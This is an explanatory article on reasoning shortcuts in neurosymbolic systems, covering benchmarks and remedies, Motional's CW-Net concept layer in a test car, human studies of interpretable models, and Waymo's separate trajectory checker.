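In general, each group of M combinations of concept values that share an answer multiplies the number of answer-preserving relabelings by M^M. The warehouse forklift had four concepts and a two-sentence rule. Of its sixteen possible combinations, twelve lead to stopping, three to slowing down and one to normal speed. That gives 12¹² × 3³ × 1¹, or about 240 trillion, relabelings that preserve every action.

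*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out an even cruder shortcut, in which a network satisfies a one-way rule, "if P then Q", by always denying P. If the main training signal were "if there is a pedestrian, brake", a network could comply perfectly by never reporting a pedestrian.

### A new rule, and a proof about the wrong symbol

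Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts do not matter to someone who needs only right answers under unchanged conditions. A shortcut does not make the answers less accurate or less consistent with the rules, but it does make the explanations wrong. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, for example, stops for a pedestrian and records that it stopped for a red light.

The danger comes when somebody edits the rules, which is one of the main things the two-part design is meant to allow. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. An engineer takes the perceiver from the car, which has never caused a wrong stop or a wrong start, and changes only the rule. The ambulance then meets a pedestrian on a road with no red light:

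1. The perceiver, with its swapped reading, reports "red light: yes, pedestrian: no".
2. The new rule allows an ambulance on an emergency call to pass a red light if there is no pedestrian.
3. The ambulance drives on toward the pedestrian.

The new rule is correct, and the perceiver has not changed. The old rule hid the swap because it treated the two concepts alike.

The engineer could have proved that the new program never outputs "go" when "pedestrian" is "yes" by checking all eight combinations of its three yes-or-no inputs (emergency, red light and pedestrian). The proof would remain correct even while the ambulance drove at people, because it concerns the symbol "pedestrian", not the people on the road. To show that people are safe, the engineer would also have to show that the perceiver reports "pedestrian" whenever someone is there. Neither an analysis of the rules nor a long record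 of right answers can establish this. It requires testing the perceiver on scenes in which somebody has marked the pedestrians, much as the tests on birds needed labeled attributes. The same problem arises when a language model translates a text into logical facts and gets one of them wrong.

### What trained systems actually learn

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut just because one exists. But *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) notes that systems trained only on answers can reach near-perfect accuracy through shortcuts, and that this undermines the safety case for these systems. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of tasks with known rules and concept values, to measure the problem.

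In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested DeepProbLog on three of the paper's tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the model adds pairs of digits after training on a restricted selection of pairs. In Kand-Logic, it answers questions about the pattern formed by colored geometric shapes. In BDD-OIA, it chooses driving actions from dashcam images, and the concepts are reasons for those actions, such as a red light or a pedestrian. The table gives the concept F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%.

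| Training | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4% | 25% | 8% |
| Labeled images used for pretraining | 55% | 91% | 5% |
| Labeled images used as prototypes | 96% | 94% | 16% |

When trained only on answers, the system named 8% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Its concept collapse, the share of concept values that a model never reports, was 67%, so on average it used about three of the ten digits. It is easier for a network to get a few sums right with three symbols than to tell ten shapes apart.

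The low score on BDD-OIA can't come entirely from shortcuts, since real street scenes are also harder to recognize. But Marconato and colleagues report that systems on this task can choose actions accurately and obey the traffic rules while confusing pedestrians with red lights. Collapse on BDD-OIA was 82%, which also suggests that the system relied on a few concept combinations that were enough to produce the actions.

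Right answers from misread symbols are much rarer in tasks that determine their concepts more tightly. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on rsbench's arithmetic tasks and found 94 right answers from wrong digits in 40,000 evaluations. All 94 occurred in multiplications by zero, where misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. For example, reading 0 × 3 as 0 × 7 still gives 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut involved 7 instead.

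Any network that occasionally misreads a digit will make some of these errors by chance. Xu estimated that chance alone would produce 6.2 per training run, but the networks made 9.4, so training had added some, though the total was still small. The errors were predictable from the rule, so an engineer can look for places where an answer doesn't depend on a symbol and test the perceiver there first.

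### Labels, extra tasks and separate detectors

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and misread the rest. Labeling only some concepts may not be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd, and DeepProbLog's concept score was still only 1%. Entropy maximization, a training term that rewards the network for using all ten digits, also gave 1% by itself. The two together gave 96%, but only 31% when the semantic loss replaced DeepProbLog, so a combination that works for one system may fail for another.

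A second task can rule out readings that fit the first. If the system must also say whether the first digit is larger in the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the earlier wrong reading fails, because it turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4. But a reading of 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still fits. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead of the comparison and write that only the true reading then remains. That isn't quite right for these two examples, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 preserves both sums and both products, neither of which depends on the order of the digits. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison leaves only the true reading.

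The ambulance rule would work the same way if it were part of training from the start. Suppose the examples include emergencies, the vehicle identifies them from its own siren, and the perceiver's outputs don't depend on the siren. In emergencies, the action depends only on "pedestrian", so that label must be right in every scene, with or without the siren. The ordinary examples require "red light" to be right whenever no pedestrian is present. Four of the 27 relabelings remain, and the three wrong ones mislabel only the light, and only when a pedestrian is present. The system could therefore still give a wrong explanation, but it could no longer overlook a pedestrian.

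Engineers can also restrict the input to each part of the perceiver. If one network received only the traffic light and another only the road, neither could output the other's concept. For the stop rule, this removes all 26 wrong relabelings. But the system must first find the traffic light and the people in the image, which requires bounding boxes drawn by hand or another network that makes its own mistakes. This remedy suits tasks with separated objects, such as two digits side by side, much better than street scenes.

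### One labeled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy needs few labels. Their perceiver turns each image into an embedding. The labeled examples of a concept define its *prototype*, which is the average of their embeddings. A new image gets a probability for each concept according to its distance from the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − z_c′‖²)

Here z is the embedding of the new image and z_c is the prototype of concept c. Training still rewards right answers, but every adjustment now also depends on which labeled examples the image resembles. This makes it harder for the model to classify a 3 as a 7 just because that gives the correct sum.

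One labeled image per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table's comparison with pretraining shows how much of this gain came from the method itself. When the same labeled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, were used only to pretrain an ordinary perceiver, the score was 55%, because later training on answers could pull the concepts away from their labels. On Kand-Logic, pretraining was nearly as good as prototypes, so most of the gain there came from the labels. The labels also have to cover every concept, since leaving out one lowered the Kand-Logic score from 94% to 65%, and leaving out two lowered it to 42%.

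Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, obtained similar gains with a method that doesn't need a training loss designed for each task. It stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules and gives more weight to those that match the prototypes. With one labeled example per concept, it recognized 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% in small Sudoku puzzles. An earlier method that searched the valid combinations without prototypes recognized 27% and 32%.

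Street scenes remain difficult. On BDD-OIA, prototypes raised the concept score from 8% to 16% with 126 fully labeled images, but results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so even this improvement is uncertain. The method assumes that images of the same concept have similar embeddings. This holds for digits and colored triangles but may fail for pedestrians, who can appear as a few dark pixels at the edge of a frame. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, researchers have tried four remedies on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none prevents all shortcuts.

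### Making the ambiguity visible

If the training data can't settle what a symbol means, the perceiver should be uncertain about it, but ordinary training usually produces a network that is confident in one arbitrary reading. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains several perceivers, usually five to ten. It rewards each one for right answers and the group for disagreeing about the concepts. One perceiver might label a pedestrian correctly while another labels it a red light, so averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of about 0.5. They all label a green light correctly, because no other reading fits the rules, so its average probability stays near 1.

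This doesn't remove any shortcut, but it indicates which symbols not to trust and which concepts to label. In experiments that Marconato and colleagues cite, asking people about the most uncertain concepts reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than standard selection methods did.

A single perceiver often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems treat the concepts as independent to keep the calculation manageable. In the two-bit task, suppose the images show 1 and 0. The perceiver should put half its probability on "1 and 0" and half on "0 and 1", because both fit the answer "different". But if it treats the bits as independent and gives each a 0.5 probability of being 1, "0 and 0" and "1 and 1" also get a quarter each. The system then gives the wrong answer half the time, so training pushes the perceiver toward false confidence in one reading.

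Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, address this without an ensemble. They average one trained network's output over all the reversible relabelings that preserve the answers. In the two-bit task, this means averaging the output with its flipped version, which splits the probability evenly between the two readings and leaves the answer unchanged. On digit tasks, the resulting confidence matched the actual error rate better than the confidence of an ensemble trained to disagree. The method requires knowing the symmetries of the rules and is exact only if the data share them.

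### Checking a task before training

It would be better to know in advance whether a task allows shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. In coNP problems, a "no" always has a short proof that can be checked quickly, which here is a single wrong reading that satisfies all the rules. There may be no short proof that a task is free of shortcuts, since that means ruling out every wrong reading. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, including showing that a logical formula can never be true. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve it quickly for every task.

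Simple tests can't replace the full search. One such test swaps each pair of concepts and checks whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap breaks the rules in a task without shortcuts, but that this can also happen in a task with shortcuts. Suppose a network learns the colors of a traffic light only from the rule that yellow follows green, red follows yellow and green follows red. Swapping any two colors breaks this order, but shifting all three by one place preserves it, so the network could call green yellow, yellow red and red green.

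The hardness result concerns the worst case, and actual tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues ran a general-purpose logic solver on eight rsbench tasks. It took less than 0.6 seconds on each, although they let it stop after finding 10,000 wrong readings. They then removed shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one network output at a time. Five of the eight tasks show the range of results.

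| Task | Network outputs | Wrong readings | Outputs fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two bits differ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Kandinsky shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA, also driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | no solution found |

For digits, the rules exclude most of the wrong readings, and two well-chosen facts exclude the rest. For BDD-OIA, the procedure fixed all 21 outputs, which amounts to defining every symbol by hand. The procedure picks facts greedily, so a better selection might need fewer. A full training set would also exclude many of the wrong readings, whereas the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for the tasks with shapes and driving scenes. Xu also objects to a separate part of their paper, which explains shortcuts through symmetries. That part assumes that all concepts share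 one set of values, although the benchmarks mix colors, shapes and yes-or-no entries. The objection doesn't affect the complexity result.

A developer can run such a check on a small task and get a definite answer, or use rsbench's approximate counter to estimate how ambiguous a larger one is. If the solver runs out of time without finding a shortcut, that isn't evidence that none exists. A clean result means that only the true reading fits every training answer, provided that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. It doesn't cover a network that gets 99% of the answers right, because that network doesn't fit every training answer. The check also works on symbols, not images, so it can't detect a perceiver that recognizes people by their orange vests.

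## Motional's test car: a concept layer inside a driving planner

Concept models are rarely tested outside benchmarks, but one has driven a real car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) inserted a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", into a neural network that had already learned to plan a car's path. The layer sits just before the network's final decision. They call the result CW-Net, for "concept-wrapper network". The researchers work at MIT and at Motional, a self-driving car company, and *Nature* published the final version of the paper in September 2026.

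### From candidate paths to a decision

The car's software works in three stages. Perception turns sensor data into s, a symbolic description of the car, other road users, the map and the route. Planning turns s into a trajectory, and control carries it out.

The original planner was a neural network with four parts:

- A scene encoder H summarizes the scene as a list of numbers, h = H(s).
- A trajectory generator G proposes k candidates, G(s) = {τ₁, …, τ_k}.
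- A second encoder E combines the summary with each candidate, z_i = E(h, τ_i).
- A reward layer R gives each candidate a score, r_i = R(z_i).

The car follows the candidate with the highest score, which is meant to be the one most like human driving. The network learned how to score candidates by applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from examples of behavior, to 80 hours of expert driving.

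CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. A concept classifier C turns z_i into concept scores, and a new reward layer R′ rates the candidate from those scores alone:

c_i = C(z_i), r′_i = R′(c_i), τ̂ = the τ_i with the highest r′_i

The new layers are trained together, while H, G and E stay fixed. The training aims to make the concept scores match labels for the type of driving scene and to make the rewards favor the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. The training data contained 130 million labeled scenes, according to MIT News in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Because CW-Net imitates the original planner rather than the human drivers, it should also reproduce that planner's mistakes, which is useful to an engineer who wants to understand them.

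In a made-up example, the planner chooses between two candidates using two concepts, and the reward is 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" + 1 × "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The car brakes, and the dashboard displays the chosen candidate's concept scores, 70% and 20%. It doesn't show the scores for driving on, although the decision depended on the difference between the two rows. If the 0.4 had been 0.9, driving on would have scored 2.1, and the car would have kept going with "approaching stopped vehicle: 90%" on the dashboard.

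### Most of the planning comes before the first concept

In this car, R′ is the reasoner and everything before it is the perceiver. The perceiver does more than recognize what is on the road, because the network proposes a set of paths and combines each one with the scene before C computes any concept scores. If G doesn't propose a swerve to the left, no concept score can make the car swerve left, and the dashboard doesn't show that the option was missing.

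The warehouse forklift had a readable list directly after perception, and a readable rule handled every step after that. Motional's car also has a symbolic description at that point, but that description goes into an opaque planner, and the named concepts appear near the end. This design clearly violates the condition that the perceiver do no hidden reasoning.

Because the concept layer comes late in the network, engineers can add CW-Net to an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and they can compare the car's driving before and after. This makes CW-Net promising for testing an opaque planner, but it does much less to confine opacity to perception.

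### Unchanged driving with unreliable concepts

Kenny and colleagues first tested the planner on nuPlan, a large benchmark for driving software, in simulations where the car's actions affect what happens next. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every driving metric by less than 1%.

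The concepts were much less reliable. The 2024 preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54% on data held back from training, with 23% precision, 77% recall and an F1 score of 0.31. On average, fewer than one in four reports of a concept matched the labels, and the classifier missed about a quarter of the cases where the label was present. Rare scene types tend to lower precision, because even occasional false alarms can outnumber the few true cases. MIT News describes the concepts as accurate in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown, in *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, notes that the published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors.

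The reward layer receives only the concept scores, so it is odd that such poor concepts can support such good driving. The scores probably carry more information than their names suggest, though this is an inference from the design and the numbers, not a finding of the paper.

The labels describe types of scene, but the planner has to choose among candidate paths within the same scene. If the concept scores depended only on the scene type, every candidate would get the same scores and therefore the same reward, and the planner couldn't choose. Every decision therefore depends on differences between candidates that the scene labels don't contain. Some of those differences may fit the names, since a path that brakes early keeps the car farther from a stopped vehicle. But the planner also has to choose between a gentle and a sharp turn, or between slightly different speeds, and scene types describe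 those differences poorly. Small variations in the scores probably encode them, as they did when 40 part names seemed to identify 158 kinds of animal and object. The training also makes this kind of encoding more likely, because the scores are soft and the two new layers learn together to copy another network's choices.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that image classification concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of the scene type "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, since a model is unlikely to identify bathrooms by their toilets if it recognizes toilets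 less well than bathrooms. CW-Net similarly seems better at copying the planner's choices than at naming the scenes behind them, although driving metrics and concept precision can't be compared directly.

The candidate paths may also explain part of the good driving. Both versions of the planner choose from the same candidates, so if G mostly proposes sensible paths, even a mediocre choice among them may hardly affect the driving metrics. Rerunning the simulations with the concept scores rounded to yes or no would help separate the two explanations.

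### Three stops and their causes

The team tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept scores as percentages. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, says the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps (Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). Three situations stood out because the driver at first misunderstood what the car was doing.

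In one test, the car repeatedly stopped next to some parked cars, shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. The driver then manually moved the car farther from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The score dropped and the car began to move. This test used a variant of Kenny and colleagues' architecture.

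At another spot, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone and repeated the run, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same changes in speed and concept score. Once aligned in time, the two runs differed by 1.12 and 1.6 on a distance measure that averaged more than 200 for random pairs of events. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had "detected" a nonexistent stopped vehicle.

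The most important test involved a cyclist. Each time the driver approached and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, the car stopped. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, even though anyone watching from outside would have concluded that the car handled cyclists well. The driver gradually noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. The car's built-in, rule-based safety systems overruled the planner and forced the stop. The correct stop hid the planner's fault, but the concept display gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner before anyone had found the cause. The cyclist's safety still depended on the rule-based systems,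 and Waymo also checks the output of its learned driver separately.

### What causal faithfulness guarantees

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is causally faithful, which "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". This is true and valuable for the main design, in which the concepts feed the reward layer. A candidate trajectory's reward depends only on its concept scores, so an engineer can change a score, recompute the rewards and see exactly how the choice of trajectory changes.

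The guarantee, however, covers only the choice among candidate trajectories. In the cyclist test, the car braked when a backup system overrode the trajectory that the planner had chosen from its concepts, which contradicts Tomov's claim that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The guarantee also doesn't cover how the scores are produced. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's similarity to training scenes labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", but cannot explain why the scenes count as similar.

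Semantic faithfulness is the further requirement that a score measure what its label describes, and the phantom vehicle shows why this matters. The researchers' interpretation is that the planner misidentified something as a stopped vehicle and braked for it. But drivers usually brake when they approach a stopped vehicle, and the classifier was trained together with a reward layer that had to reproduce braking. The score may therefore have come to measure something closer to whether the car should brake. If so, it would rise before many kinds of stops, including this one, and the planner would not have misidentified anything as a vehicle.

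The evidence fits both readings. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause but didn't show what had raised the score. Across all the tests, scores above 0.5 tended to go with a drop in speed, as they would if the score were a general braking signal. On the first reading, an engineer looking for the fault would search the scene for whatever resembles a vehicle, while on the second, the label is misleading. Driving up to a red light on an empty road would be one way to tell the readings apart, because a score for stopped vehicles should stay low there, while a score for braking should rise.

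If the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, the classifier could only have learned to predict "close to cyclist" from things that tend to accompany them, such as the layout of the road. Its low score correctly reflected that the planner wasn't taking the rider into account, but the driver couldn't know that from the display, because a classifier that misses a quarter of true cases will sometimes report a low score even when the planner does take the object into account. Slowing down was sensible either way, but engineers had to examine the planner's inputs and chosen trajectories to find out whether the planner or the classifier had missed the cyclist.

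### What people learned from the display

One driver's experience can't show whether such explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and a control group received a generic explanation so that both groups had something to read. Everyone rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea. Average agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the CW-Net group.

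The effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.58, meaning the difference was 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings. Few explanations of machine learning models have such a large effect. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the control group would have agreed more with the mistaken idea than a random person from the other group about 87% of the time.

The result is narrow, however, because in each situation the researchers already knew that the driver's first idea was wrong and that the concept pointed to a better one. The study therefore shows that people change their minds when a helpful explanation contradicts a mistaken belief, but not how they respond when the explanation is wrong, which the precision figure suggests would happen often.

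The Rundown describes two broader studies in the published paper. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. The other analyzed results from 99 participants and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. It used recordings made on public roads, in Las Vegas according to MIT News, while a person drove the car. In both studies, people became better at predicting what the vehicle would do, and in the larger one this included surprising events. Whether the display would prevent crashes remains unknown.

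### Clear models and missed mistakes

Predicting a model's output is different from noticing that the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured the two separately in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a simple weighted sum of either two or eight features, depending on the participant's group. Within each group, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were identical for the apartments used for comparison, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

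People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more likely to follow it, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

The researchers then presented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who were shown the model's weights, which included the cause of the error, corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US median.

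Two changes to the procedure helped. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they knew that a model existed, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note about an apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with detail and distracted them from the unusual apartment. If so, readable reasoning can make errors harder to catch when people study it instead of the case.

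Longer concept lists make this worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in an image and guess which of four classes a model had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts and used ten example images per class instead.

| Shown to participants | Present concepts recognized | Median time per image | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
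| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column is derived from the concepts that people marked, so their recognition errors carried over into the prediction. The advantage over example images was at most five percentage points, and results varied widely between people. Given a choice between simpler and more complete explanations, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, which rules out the full list of 112 bird attributes. Even that limit seems high for a moving car. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 240 meters in the time that people needed for eight concepts, though glancing at a few percentages is less work for a driver than judging every concept.

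*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) examined concept bottleneck models directly by letting experts and laypeople change a model's concepts. Only about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors. The rest adjusted features, apparently to explore how the model would respond. Laypeople who worked with an accurate model also mostly adjusted features, and laypeople intervened more when the model was inaccurate. These results suggest that people can use interventions to learn how a model behaves, but according to the paper, such probing takes effort and may not be practical or obvious for every user.

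Visible concept errors may also make people doubt a model's correct answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested people on phishing emails and bird photographs, using models with six concepts. Two of the researchers labeled each example by hand, because the existing labels came from language models for the emails and from species lists for the birds. They then analyzed only the cases in which the model's final answer was right. The effect of concept errors on people's accuracy depended on the kind of AI support they received, and in one condition the errors made almost no difference. The evidence is at most a hint, because the analysis was exploratory, the result was only just significant (p = 0.042), and no example had more than two wrong concepts.

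### Why the display helped in the test car

The results from Motional's car and from the apartment experiments conflict less than they seem to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people can predict a simple, clear model more easily, and the CW-Net studies mainly measured this kind of prediction. The cyclist test goes further, because the display prompted a driver to doubt a planner that really was dangerous. Several features of the setting probably made that easier.

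The driver could see the cyclist without the display, so a score below 1% stood out as a mismatch. In the apartment experiments, people also did better when they had formed their own estimate before they saw the model. The display also gave the driver new information, because the car's smooth stop didn't reveal that the planner had overlooked the cyclist. Participants in the apartment experiments, by contrast, could already see an apartment's bathrooms without the model.

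The team also had time to repeat a run, remove the cone or move the car, and check whether the concept had led them to a correct prediction. An engineer and a researcher were on board, and a backup system was in place to stop an unsafe plan from endangering the cyclist. These conditions suit debugging, and the strongest case for CW-Net is as a tool for test engineers.

An ordinary driver in traffic has few of these advantages. According to the project's website, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. False reports would also be a problem over a long drive. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road several times an hour may learn to ignore the display and could then miss an important low score.

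## Waymo's driver: a readable scene description used for checking

In Motional's cyclist test, rule-based backup software kept the rider safe by overruling the planner. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes this kind of check central to its design. Its cars produce a readable description of the scene, which the learned planner uses along with unlabeled numbers that come directly from perception. A separate layer then checks the path the planner proposes.

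### Two kinds of output from perception

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post from December 2025, describes a network with three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs a list of objects with their attributes, and also embeddings.
- A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated situations from camera images.
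- A "world decoder" takes in the results of both, predicts what other road users will do, produces map elements and generates trajectories for the car.

The objects, attributes and map elements have names that people understand, but the embeddings don't. During training, error signals flow back through the entire network, so the encoder learns to put whatever helps the decoder drive into its embeddings. Drawing on an earlier Waymo paper, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that each object has its own learned vector, which for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs.

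A simplified version of the design looks like this:

(ĉ, z) = g(x), τ = f(ĉ, z), and the car follows τ only if V(τ, ĉ) = "accept"

Here ĉ is the named description, z the embeddings, τ the proposed trajectory and V the check. In a concept bottleneck model, f would receive only ĉ, whereas Waymo's design includes z as a wide side channel.

If an engineer deleted a cyclist from ĉ, a strict two-part system would drive as if the cyclist weren't there. Waymo's planner might still steer around the cyclist, because z also contains the rider, and only the check would lose the information. Like other side channels, z improves accuracy but prevents a full explanation of the car's decisions. It also makes training less likely to hide extra information in the named values, because that information can pass through z instead.

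### Why developers gave up strict modules

Early self-driving software was closer to the strict design. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry used one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and a third to recognize when a light turned green. Programmers decided what each module passed on. The record for a vehicle might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on.

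Each handover of this kind discards information. A module might give the same report, "pedestrian, on curb, speed zero", for someone reading a phone and for someone looking over their shoulder for a gap in traffic. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

The rules were also a problem. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". A car stuck behind a double-parked van, for instance, has to weigh the delay against the risk of crossing the center line, and a programmer would have to put a number on that trade-off. Tesla scrapped its old code and trained a network end to end instead. Such a network learns the trade-off from data, but nobody can read off how it weighs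 delay against risk. Elluswamy's remark about debugging suggests that Tesla knew the new system would be harder to debug.

Waymo shares much of this criticism and has also moved to fewer, larger models. But it objects to purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw pixels into steering commands with no readable output in between, making it hard for engineers to find out why a system made a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo's post gives no measurements to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes favor a company with Waymo's head start.

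The two camps are also closer than their slogans suggest. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo notes that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which a system with several modules can use too. Wayve, a startup that advertises a single network for the whole driving task, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. The camps still disagree about whether a car should produce readable intermediate results and have a separate component check its plans. The object list is useful for testing because engineers who know what is in a scene can compare it with the encoder's list. This tests whether the listed facts match the scene, but not whether the planner relies on them.

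### What a checker can guarantee

An explicit check calculates whether the proposed path would hit any object on the list. If the calculation is correct and the objects move as predicted, no accepted path hits a listed object. This holds for any planner, however opaque, so an inspector doesn't have to understand how the planner reached its decision. That is an advantage over designs that depend on people reading the reasoning.

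As with the ambulance's rules, a proof about listed objects protects people only if the list includes them and gives their locations roughly correctly. The predictions must also cover what those people do next, and the car needs a safe alternative if its plan fails the check.

A made-up case shows what happens when an object is missing. A car is traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), and a chain hangs across the road 40 meters ahead. The planner proposes continuing at the same speed, and the check covers the next three seconds, or 45 meters.

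1. If the list contains the chain, the path reaches it after 2.7 seconds. The check rejects the path and the car brakes at 8 m/s², stopping within 15²/(2 × 8) = 14 meters.
2. If the list omits the chain, the path crosses an empty road. The check accepts it, and the car hits the chain at full speed.
3. If the chain first appears on the list at a distance of 10 meters, the check rejects the path too late. The car hits the chain at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 10), or about 8 meters per second.

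Better rules would not help in the second case, because the check correctly judged the scene it received. Waymo cars have hit chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to a recall described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The filing gives no cause, so it's unclear whether perception missed those barriers.

The planner might still avoid an unlisted chain if the embeddings contain it. The planner and the check protect against each other's mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones. Suppose the planner misses one hazard in 10,000 and the check misses one in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in ten million cases. If every planner error comes from perception that the check shares, both miss it once in 10,000 cases, and the check adds no protection against missed objects. The two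 probably share some errors, although Waymo calls its validation layer independent. According to Waymo's description from December, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them.

The layer may not be fully readable either. In August 2026, Waymo called it "AI-based" and said it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check paths against physical limits and traffic laws. A provable guarantee covers only the explicit calculations in such a layer, and Waymo has not specified which parts those are.

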